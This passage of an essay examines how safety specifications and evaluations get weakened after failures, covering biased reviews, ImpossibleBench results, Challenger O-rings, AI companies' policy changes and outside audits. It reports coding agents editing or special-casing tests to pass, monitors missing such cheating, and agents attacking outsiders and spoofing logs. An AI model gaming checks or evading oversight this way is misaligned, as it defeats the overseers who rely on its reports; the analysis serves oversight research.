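A specification can become weaker without anyone intending it. Each change may have a reasonable justification, such as a false alarm or an unrealistic requirement. But people look for faults in a specification when a model fails it and rarely when a model passes, so most changes make the specification easier to pass.

### Repeated reviews and one-sided audits

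Suppose an agent has broken a sound rule, and its developer holds a review to decide whether the rule was at fault. The reviewers are careful and wrongly excuse a real violation only 10% of the time. If they excuse this one, nobody raises it again. If they don't, someone finds a new argument and asks for another review. With a limit of five reviews, the chance that one of them excuses the violation is

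1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Repeating reviews also makes the verdict "specification fault" less reliable. Suppose 80 of 100 failures are real violations and 20 come from faulty rules, and each review recognises a faulty rule 90% of the time but wrongly excuses a real violation 10% of the time. After one review of each failure, the developer has excused 18 correctly and 8 wrongly, so 69% of the excuses are right. If the developer instead reviews each failure up to five times, stopping once a review excuses it, they excuse all 20 failures caused by faulty rules but also about 33 violations, so only 38% of the excuses are right.

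These figures assume that the reviews are independent. Reviewers who see the same evidence five times will mostly repeat their first answer, so the chance of a wrong excuse is below 41%. Pressure to release the model could raise it. New evidence is a good reason to hold a second review, as long as it can also reopen a case that the first review excused.

Auditing only the failures causes a similar bias. Suppose a grader passes a model 400 times and fails it 100 times, and a tenth of each kind of verdict is wrong. The audit can then correct the 10 wrong failures, but it will miss the 40 wrong passes.

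| | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's verdicts | 400 | 80% |
| After correcting both kinds of error | 400 − 40 + 10 = 370 | 74% |
| After correcting only the failures | 400 + 10 = 410 | 82% |

The one-sided audit corrects ten real mistakes and makes no new ones, but it makes the score less accurate. The remaining error is the number of bad outputs that passed, which tends to grow as models pass more items.

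The developer doesn't have to check all 400 passes. A random sample of 50 passes and 50 failures would contain about five wrong verdicts in each group, which scales up to the 40 wrong passes and 10 wrong failures. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also concentrated on problems that a model often failed, but OpenAI used the result to abandon the benchmark. The audit would have produced this bias if OpenAI had used it to raise its own model's score.

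### Coding agents that alter the tests

A coding agent that works until its tests pass has an incentive similar to that of a developer who repeats reviews until one excuses the agent under review. If the coding agent can also edit the tests, it can pass them by weakening the specification.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description, either by changing a single expected value or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. They instructed the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so an agent that obeyed would score zero.

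GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with shorter problems, it passed only 2.9% of the altered tasks with one wrong value.

The Claude models mostly edited the test files. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one task, the tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that counts as equal to any text. Other agents wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted calls to a function and returned a different result on the second call.

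One of the edits repaired a faulty test. Zhong and colleagues had altered the test so that it required a copied setting to differ from the original, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition. The agent had no authority to change the specification, even though the specification was wrong. A developer who saw only the passing result couldn't tell this repair from the removal of a correct test.

Several changes reduced the cheating:

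- When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
- On conflicting LiveCodeBench tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. With the same instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time.
- Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that cost and stopped the edits, but not the other methods.

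By contrast, allowing several attempts across all the models raised success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

AI monitors that read the agents' transcripts caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, the task was to make a database tool stop relying on outdated option names, but the altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted this explanation, as a busy human reviewer might have.

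Those models date from 2025, but agents tested in 2026 still score much better on tests they can see than on hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest gaps grow with the size of the project, by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. In the worst case among projects of more than 25,000 lines, the program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some of these programs may have been genuine attempts that failed.

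### When a model writes both the specification and the proof

A proof checker only checks the statement it is given, so a wrong program can pass if that statement is too weak. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a human-written specification for a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the original list and occurs once in the result. A model wrote a program that always returns an empty list. No number is in an empty list or occurs once in it, so an empty result meets this requirement. An empty list also counts as sorted, so the checker accepted the program.

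A model that also writes the specification can create such a gap itself. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same program postconditions of different strengths in different attempts. The verifier accepted the program every time, even though one set of postconditions allowed results that should have been impossible. Tests with known answers exposed the errors. Ordinary tests missed a few other faults, so the researchers added statements that were supposed to fail. With these statements, Opus 4.5 corrected all four affected programs.

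Researchers also use several filters to catch specifications that are too weak. One is to compare the model's specification with the one it started from, which is impossible when the model writes a specification from scratch. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) recorded whether each condition had stayed equivalent or become stronger, weaker or otherwise different, so that a model could not succeed by proving something easier.

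Researchers can test a specification on right and wrong answers. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* describes a filter that keeps only specifications that accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. The check on wrong answers is less rigorous, because it attempts a proof only if a language model first judges that the specification accepts a wrong answer. If the model wrongly judges that the specification rejects the answer, a weak specification passes the filter.

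Added assumptions need a different filter, because anything can be proved from assumptions that contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of a published result about Fresnel integrals. A translation back into ordinary mathematics seemed faithful to the original, but the assumptions about the order and completeness of a list of solutions could not both be true. To catch such contradictions, the researchers now replace the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless one and run the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

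As a related precaution, *Spec-Harness* tries to prove both a claim and its opposite. If the specification relies on helper functions that have their own specifications, the result counts only when exactly one proof succeeds, because contradictory helper specifications would allow both.

### The Challenger O-rings

A well-documented case of people weakening a safety requirement step by step came before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The engineers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, and the second ring was a backup in case the first failed.

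| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a ring on the shuttle's second flight | Flights continued |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring might not seal if the first failed | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup, then waived the requirement for one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Engineers judged it acceptable, because they predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
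| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring after an unusually cold launch | The contractor, Morton Thiokol, said the cold had made this more likely but accepted the risk for the next flight |
| April 1985 | A first ring had failed to seal, and gas had eroded the second | NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA and Thiokol had responded to O-ring damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. They came to treat damage that the design had not allowed for as evidence that the joint could survive it.

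The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. They had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings, and because damage had occurred on both cold and warm days, the link with cold looked weak. The commission later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. All four launches with O-rings below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer launches. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden this pattern, and an audit that covers only failures hides patterns in the same way.

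The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that the process did not require anyone to break them or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. After each sign of danger, the managers acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. Each acceptance then became the starting point for the next review.

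The main criticism of her account is that it gives too little weight to power. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that explaining the decision by culture obscures the managers' power to overrule the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months before the launch that a failed joint could cost lives. In the prelaunch discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection.

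Vaughan's explanation fits the years of accepted erosion well, but Perrow's objection is stronger for the final evening, when the engineers had recognised the danger. The case can't show how often this process ends in disaster, because organisations that accept an anomaly and turn out to be right seldom face a public inquiry.

### Changes to AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which safeguards they need before they develop or release a model with dangerous capabilities. The company writes the requirements, decides whether it has met them, and can change them.

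The ASL-3 level of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, includes a standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The standard had always excluded some threats, but until May 2025 the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under pressure from a state. On 14 May Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) calls this a "minor revision".

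Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to its announcement, the company hadn't determined whether the model needed them, but its policy required them until it could rule out the need.

Anthropic justified the narrower standard by arguing that stolen weights were not a major part of the risk at this level. Its concern was mainly that the model might help amateurs with weapons, and amateurs were unlikely to steal a model. Critics replied that the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff, depending on how many had access to the systems that process the weights. Criminals often get in by hijacking an employee's access, so a standard that excludes insiders could also protect less against outsiders.

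The timing also made the critics suspicious, because they saw little reason for Anthropic to change the standard that week if its security already met it. They acknowledged that the company might have complied in some temporary way that was too costly to continue. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had complied, because they had no independent assessment against the old standard.

Anthropic had handled an earlier change more openly. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests are worse at finding what a model can do. Readers could see the requirement it had missed, the new one and the reason for the change. The log also includes changes that made the policy stricter, such as new capability thresholds in March 2025.

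Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but that the policy in force when it released Opus 4 contained no public definition. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic said that it had left the higher levels largely undefined on purpose and "hoped" to develop them. The announcement didn't mention that this had been a commitment.

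Version 3.0, published in February 2026, made a larger change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it dropped Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

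Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it might need at higher levels could also be impossible for one company to provide, such as a security standard that the research organisation RAND, which wrote it, described as "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

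Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Its decision not to do this counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found weakened requirements much harder to notice than a withdrawn pledge. But the pledge mattered most when keeping it would require sacrifices, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments deserve trust.

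Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are ready or obliged to stop it when they see signs of trouble. Without a binding pledge, Anthropic will pause only if it is willing to, so outsiders can't predict when it will pause or say it has broken a promise if it doesn't.

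OpenAI's framework allows the company to weaken its requirements later. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* said that if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this sentence. The full text of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

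OpenAI's reason is that a competitor's release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is plausible if anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from the competitor. But the condition that OpenAI remain more protective than the competitor is weak. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's block 40%, OpenAI could go down to 45% and still satisfy it.

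The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a reduction, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The increase in risk may look small because the competitor has already raised the baseline. If several companies had the same clause, each could cite the least careful company. Still, OpenAI published the clause and its conditions in advance, so outsiders can check a later adjustment against them.

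The same document has a stricter rule for "Critical" capabilities, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for that level. The document also says that OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold and required stronger safeguards.

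The old rule called for specifying those safeguards, so the revision is not in itself a weakening. But OpenAI was revising its rules when it already had a model that would need to satisfy them. That is a reason to check whether the new requirements are as strict as the risk warrants, or only as strict as Astra's safeguards could meet.

### Signs of a quiet weakening

Outsiders rarely know why a company changed a requirement, but they can ask who proposed the change, when the company made it and how openly. They can also ask whether the company would have made the change if its model had passed, and whether it applied the new requirement to old results. The table compares Anthropic's two policy changes with its correction of the airline policy in τ²-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 had used loopholes to change tickets.

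| Question | Security footnote, May 2025 | Pause commitment, February 2026 | Airline policy in τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the change come? | Eight days before the release it affected | Before Anthropic reached the higher levels | After the model had failed |
| Who proposed it? | The company that had to meet the standard | The company that had made the commitment | The company whose model had failed |
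| Did the company announce it? | Yes, in a public log, as "minor" | Yes, with detailed reasons | Yes, and it sent the correction to the benchmark's creators |
| Would it have made the change if it had expected to pass? | Unknown, though the timing raises doubt | Probably not, since difficulty was one of its reasons | Probably not, since the failures drew attention to the wording |
| Did it reassess old results? | The log gives no assessment under the old wording | New risk reports must discuss gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry | Yes, it also retested earlier models |

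No single answer settles the matter. Three of the answers for the airline correction are suspicious, but the correction was probably right because the written policy had left out what the airline wanted. People usually discover a bad rule when something fails it, so a revision after a failure can be honest. The February change was made openly, but it was still a weakening, since openness helps outsiders judge a change but doesn't make up for lost protection.

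The most revealing question is whether the company would have made the change if its model had passed. It is also the hardest to answer about a single revision, so it helps to look at several years of them. If a company reviews the checks its models pass as well as those they fail, some of its corrections should make its models look worse. If every correction has helped its models, the company has probably been looking for faults mainly in the checks they failed.

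Reassessing old results reveals gradual weakening even when each step seemed reasonable. NASA could have counted the flights that violated the original expectation of no O-ring damage, and separately counted those that exceeded the latest damage limit. The first count would have kept growing even while the second made the joints look acceptable.

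## Who decides, on what evidence, and what happens meanwhile

A developer often has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has finished investigating its failure. Waiting costs money, but a faulty model may harm its users. The developer therefore needs to know how sure it must be before releasing the model, and who should judge that.

### A threshold for holding the model back

Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model is at fault. A developer who wrongly blames the model pays a cost C_M, such as a delayed release or retraining that makes a sound model worse. A developer who wrongly blames the specification pays C_S, which includes whatever harm the model goes on to do. Holding the model back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_M, and releasing it has an expected cost of p × C_S. The developer should hold it back when

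p > C_M / (C_M + C_S).

If C_S is twenty times C_M, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A developer who is 90% sure that the rule was at fault should still hold the model back, because the remaining 10% is above the threshold.

The threshold can also tell the developer of the coding agent how many reruns to do. In the decisive rerun, a user's file already has the name that the agent usually gives its script. Suppose the developer starts with p = 30%, and that a careless agent would overwrite the file in 10% of reruns while a careful one never would. After n reruns in which the file survives,

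p = (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.7).

Twenty reruns bring p down to 5.0%, just above the threshold. Thirty bring it to 1.8%, and the developer can release the agent. An agent that overwrites a file once in a thousand runs would probably pass too, so the result depends on the failure rate the developer wants to detect.

The costs are guesses, but the decision often doesn't depend on their exact values. At p = 30%, releasing the model is right only if C_S is less than 2.3 times C_M, and few people would say that losing a customer's database is only twice as bad as a short delay. The exact values matter most when p is near the threshold, where more evidence will usually help more than arguing about costs. A developer who wants to release a model can always guess a low C_S, and estimates of p are open to the same wishful thinking. The developer can at least write down the cost ratio before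 the run, when nobody knows which decision it will favour.

A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If p is 6% in every case, the developer will hold back about 16 sound models for each faulty one, and people stop taking such alarms seriously. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton sounded alarms while volunteers were busy with another task. About 90% of the volunteers responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Reviewers who did the same would respond to only about 6% of alarms and ignore almost every real fault.

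The developer could count this lost attention as part of C_M. Doubling C_M would raise the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%. It is usually better to have a less disruptive response available. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that a company has many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model, such as stricter monitoring that makes the model safer but less useful. The coding agent's developer could make every deletion wait for a person's approval during the investigation. This is much less disruptive than holding the agent back, so it is worth doing at a much lower p.

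### Safeguards against a convenient verdict

The threshold does little good if the people who estimate p want a particular verdict. Five safeguards make it harder for them to reach it.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the pass criteria and permitted exceptions before the run | People inventing an exception once they know the result | A rule with a known fault stays in force until the next version |
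| Use judges who don't know which model or verdict is at stake | Leniency towards a favoured model | Someone has to prepare each case, and the judges lose some context |
| Keep those who need the model to pass from changing the specification | People loosening a requirement to meet a release date | Repairs take longer, and outsiders may know the system less well |
| Audit a random sample of passes along with the failures | Corrections that only ever raise the score | Reviewers spend much of their time on correct verdicts |
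| Publish a log of every change | Quiet weakening | The log may reveal test items or trade secrets |

The best evidence for fixing criteria in advance comes from medicine, where researchers now register a trial's main outcome before they run it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became usual, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Medicine changed in other ways over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains some of it.

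Registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their registered plans, and only 9 had reported their outcomes as planned. So a developer who sets criteria in advance also needs someone to check the final report against them.

Sometimes the criteria turn out to be wrong, as the airline policy in τ²-bench did. The developer can then publish the result under both the old and new wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says companies should honour a preset threshold even when a case seems not to count, and should set a high bar for changing the rules while an event is pending. That is a sensible default, because people most want an exception when a case seems not to count.

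Direct evidence also supports blind judging. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 21 trials that had used two sets of assessors, one of which knew who had received the treatment. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Hickey's blind sorting of failed proofs in SaltBench shows that AI researchers can work this way too. Blinding is harder with long transcripts, because a judge may recognise a familiar model from its style, and someone outside the group has to remove the model's name and any mention of the release date.

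Most of the evidence for separating roles comes from failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a new flight control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed the system could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but on the finished aircraft it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf, and managers at the regulator had urged its engineers to delegate more and finish sooner.

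Software changes in medical devices have a similar history. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration analysed 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, the defect came from a change the manufacturer made after the first version went on sale. These figures are a strong reason to retest after every change. But neither they nor the aviation case shows how many bad changes a formal approval process stops, so the evidence for change control is weaker than the evidence for registration and blinding.

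A public log is useful mostly because it lets other people check the developer's changes. Critics could argue about Anthropic's exclusion of insiders from its security standard because the company had listed the change. If a full log would reveal test items that later models might train on, the developer can publish the reason for each change and keep the items private.

A named person should decide whether the model or the specification is wrong. That person should understand what the rule was meant to protect and should not be responsible for meeting the release date. The model's developers should give evidence, since they know the most about it, but they shouldn't take part in the decision. In a small company, everyone may need the model to pass, in which case someone outside the company has to decide.

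### Records that make a later verdict possible

Anthropic changed its verdict on the summer's incidents six weeks after announcing it, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets the full message history and snapshots of the file system as a minimum, and prefers an environment that investigators can run again. Each record answers a different question about the deleted script:

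| Record | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| The full transcript, including the model's reasoning and whatever the grader saw | Did the user confirm the deletion, and did the grader know? |
| Snapshots of the disk before and after the run | Who had created the file, and did anything else change? |
| A working copy of the environment, with the same model version and settings | Would the agent have deleted a user's file of that name? |
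| The rule and grading instructions in force that day | Did the rule already contain an exception? |

Without the snapshots, for instance, the developer might know that "temp_task_solver.py" was gone but not whose it was. Nobody could run the decisive test without the old model version. If the model used a live website, investigators may have to use a language model to imitate the site's replies, which makes the rerun less convincing.

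Investigators also need records they can trust. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in that case were spoofed. METR warned in an October entry in its *Updates* that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and advised companies to protect the tools that record agents' activity as critical security infrastructure. A developer should at least store transcripts somewhere the agent can't write to, and compare them with a log that the agent didn't produce.

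Keeping everything is expensive, and transcripts can contain customers' private data, so companies have good reasons to delete them. But deleting them after a few months would be too soon, because one of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026 and the company found it only in August.

### Outside review in 2026

Anthropic found that incident because it was preparing for an outside review. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar or worse severity.

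Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks. Both sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks necessary. Eight weeks from the announcement on 9 September would have ended in early November. A month later, METR's home page featured an investigation at OpenAI but no report on Anthropic's incidents.

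The OpenAI investigation is the closest guide to what such a review can do. OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's report, whose opening beSpacific (2026) reproduces, mainly covers one week in July and excludes earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI also wrote its own report. Redwood Research, whose employee took part in the investigation, says the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

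METR's published reviews differ a good deal in what the reviewers could see and what the company could withhold:

| Review | What METR had to work with | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, August | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, staff interviews and six days at OpenAI | OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
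| One section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Only the company's own report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Extensive internal evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. For the November review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its choice among them.

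Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do their review before Anthropic widened METR's access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team much the same access as employees have. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

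People disagree about whether METR is independent enough. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

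*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned about the dangers of AI. Such links might lead an evaluator to judge a company too harshly, whereas Gyges worries about evaluators who are too lenient.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because a reviewer who can only publish can't make a company hold back a model. The social ties matter less if people without them can check the work. Anthropic has published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, so anyone who doubts METR or the company can read it, but they can't check redacted evidence this way.

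Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can audit these risks yet. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, though she gives her own views in the essay. She argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If she is right, even a perfectly independent auditor would have to rely on judgement. A single incident is somewhat easier to audit, since a reviewer can rerun a saved transcript and check whether the company's result holds.

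### Reporting before the investigation is over

The law may require a report long before anyone has a reliable verdict. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. A full investigation may take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's account of METR's proposals. UK AISI's full report on Mythos 5 came eleven weeks after its first.

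California's law contains no exemption for a developer who suspects that the test was at fault. It does define critical incidents narrowly. They are:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

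The last item excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This depends on the test's purpose, not on whether the test worked. If a model deceived its developer during a badly configured test of something else, such as programming skill, the developer might well have to report it. The same is probably true in New York, whose act largely follows California's definitions.

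The attacks that Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed would probably fall outside California's definition, because nobody was physically hurt and the deception was aimed mainly at outsiders. The deleted script would fall outside it too. A developer who reports only what the law requires will leave out most of the failures others could learn from.

SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, so a first report can describe what the model did, what it had access to and who was affected without stating the cause. Anthropic could have disclosed the same facts on 30 July without the verdict it later withdrew.

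In the meantime the developer should prefer measures that help whichever verdict turns out to be right. Cutting a test network off from the internet protects outsiders from both a reckless model and a careless tester. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic lifered its pause on outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models on 31 August, with new rules for the testers, although its investigation wasn't complete. Resuming the tests is defensible if the new rules would contain a model as badly behaved as Mythos 5, but it would be much harder to defend if they relied on the model's good judgement, which was still under investigation.

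### A record form

A one-page form can record the verdict and the reasons for it, so that someone who disagrees a year later knows what to check. This example continues the hypothetical case of the coding agent and its script.

| Entry | The deleted temporary file |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent deleted "temp_task_solver.py" without confirmation in 18 of 20 runs |
| Rule in force | "Never delete a file without the user's confirmation"; no exceptions agreed before the run |
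| What happened | Disk snapshots confirm the deletion and no other change; the transcript contains no confirmation |
| Judgement by people who had not seen the rule | Acceptable, provided that the agent had identified the script as its own |
| Fair reading that permits it | None; the notes on the rule say that it covers every file |
| Rerun with one change | With a user's file already under that name, the agent chose another name in 30 of 30 runs |
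| Verdict | Specification fault: the rule is too strict |
| Probability that the agent is at fault | 30% before the reruns with the user's file, 1.8% after them |
| Threshold for holding it back | 4.8%, from a cost ratio of 20 written down before the run |
| Interim measure | Every deletion waited for a person's approval until the reruns were complete |
| Who decided | The head of data protection; the agent's developers gave evidence but had no vote |
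| Repair | Add "except files this session created and no one else has changed" |
| Test of the repair | Correct on six must-fail and four must-pass cases; a colleague who hasn't seen the new wording is writing more |
| Audit of passes | 50 chosen at random; reviewers found two bad deletions that the grader had missed, and opened a separate record for each |
| Earlier models | Regrade their saved runs under the new rule, and publish both scores |
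| Records kept | Transcripts, snapshots, environment, model version, rule and grading instructions, for three years |
| Reopen if | Anyone finds a run in which the agent deletes a file it did not create, or the file records prove unreliable |
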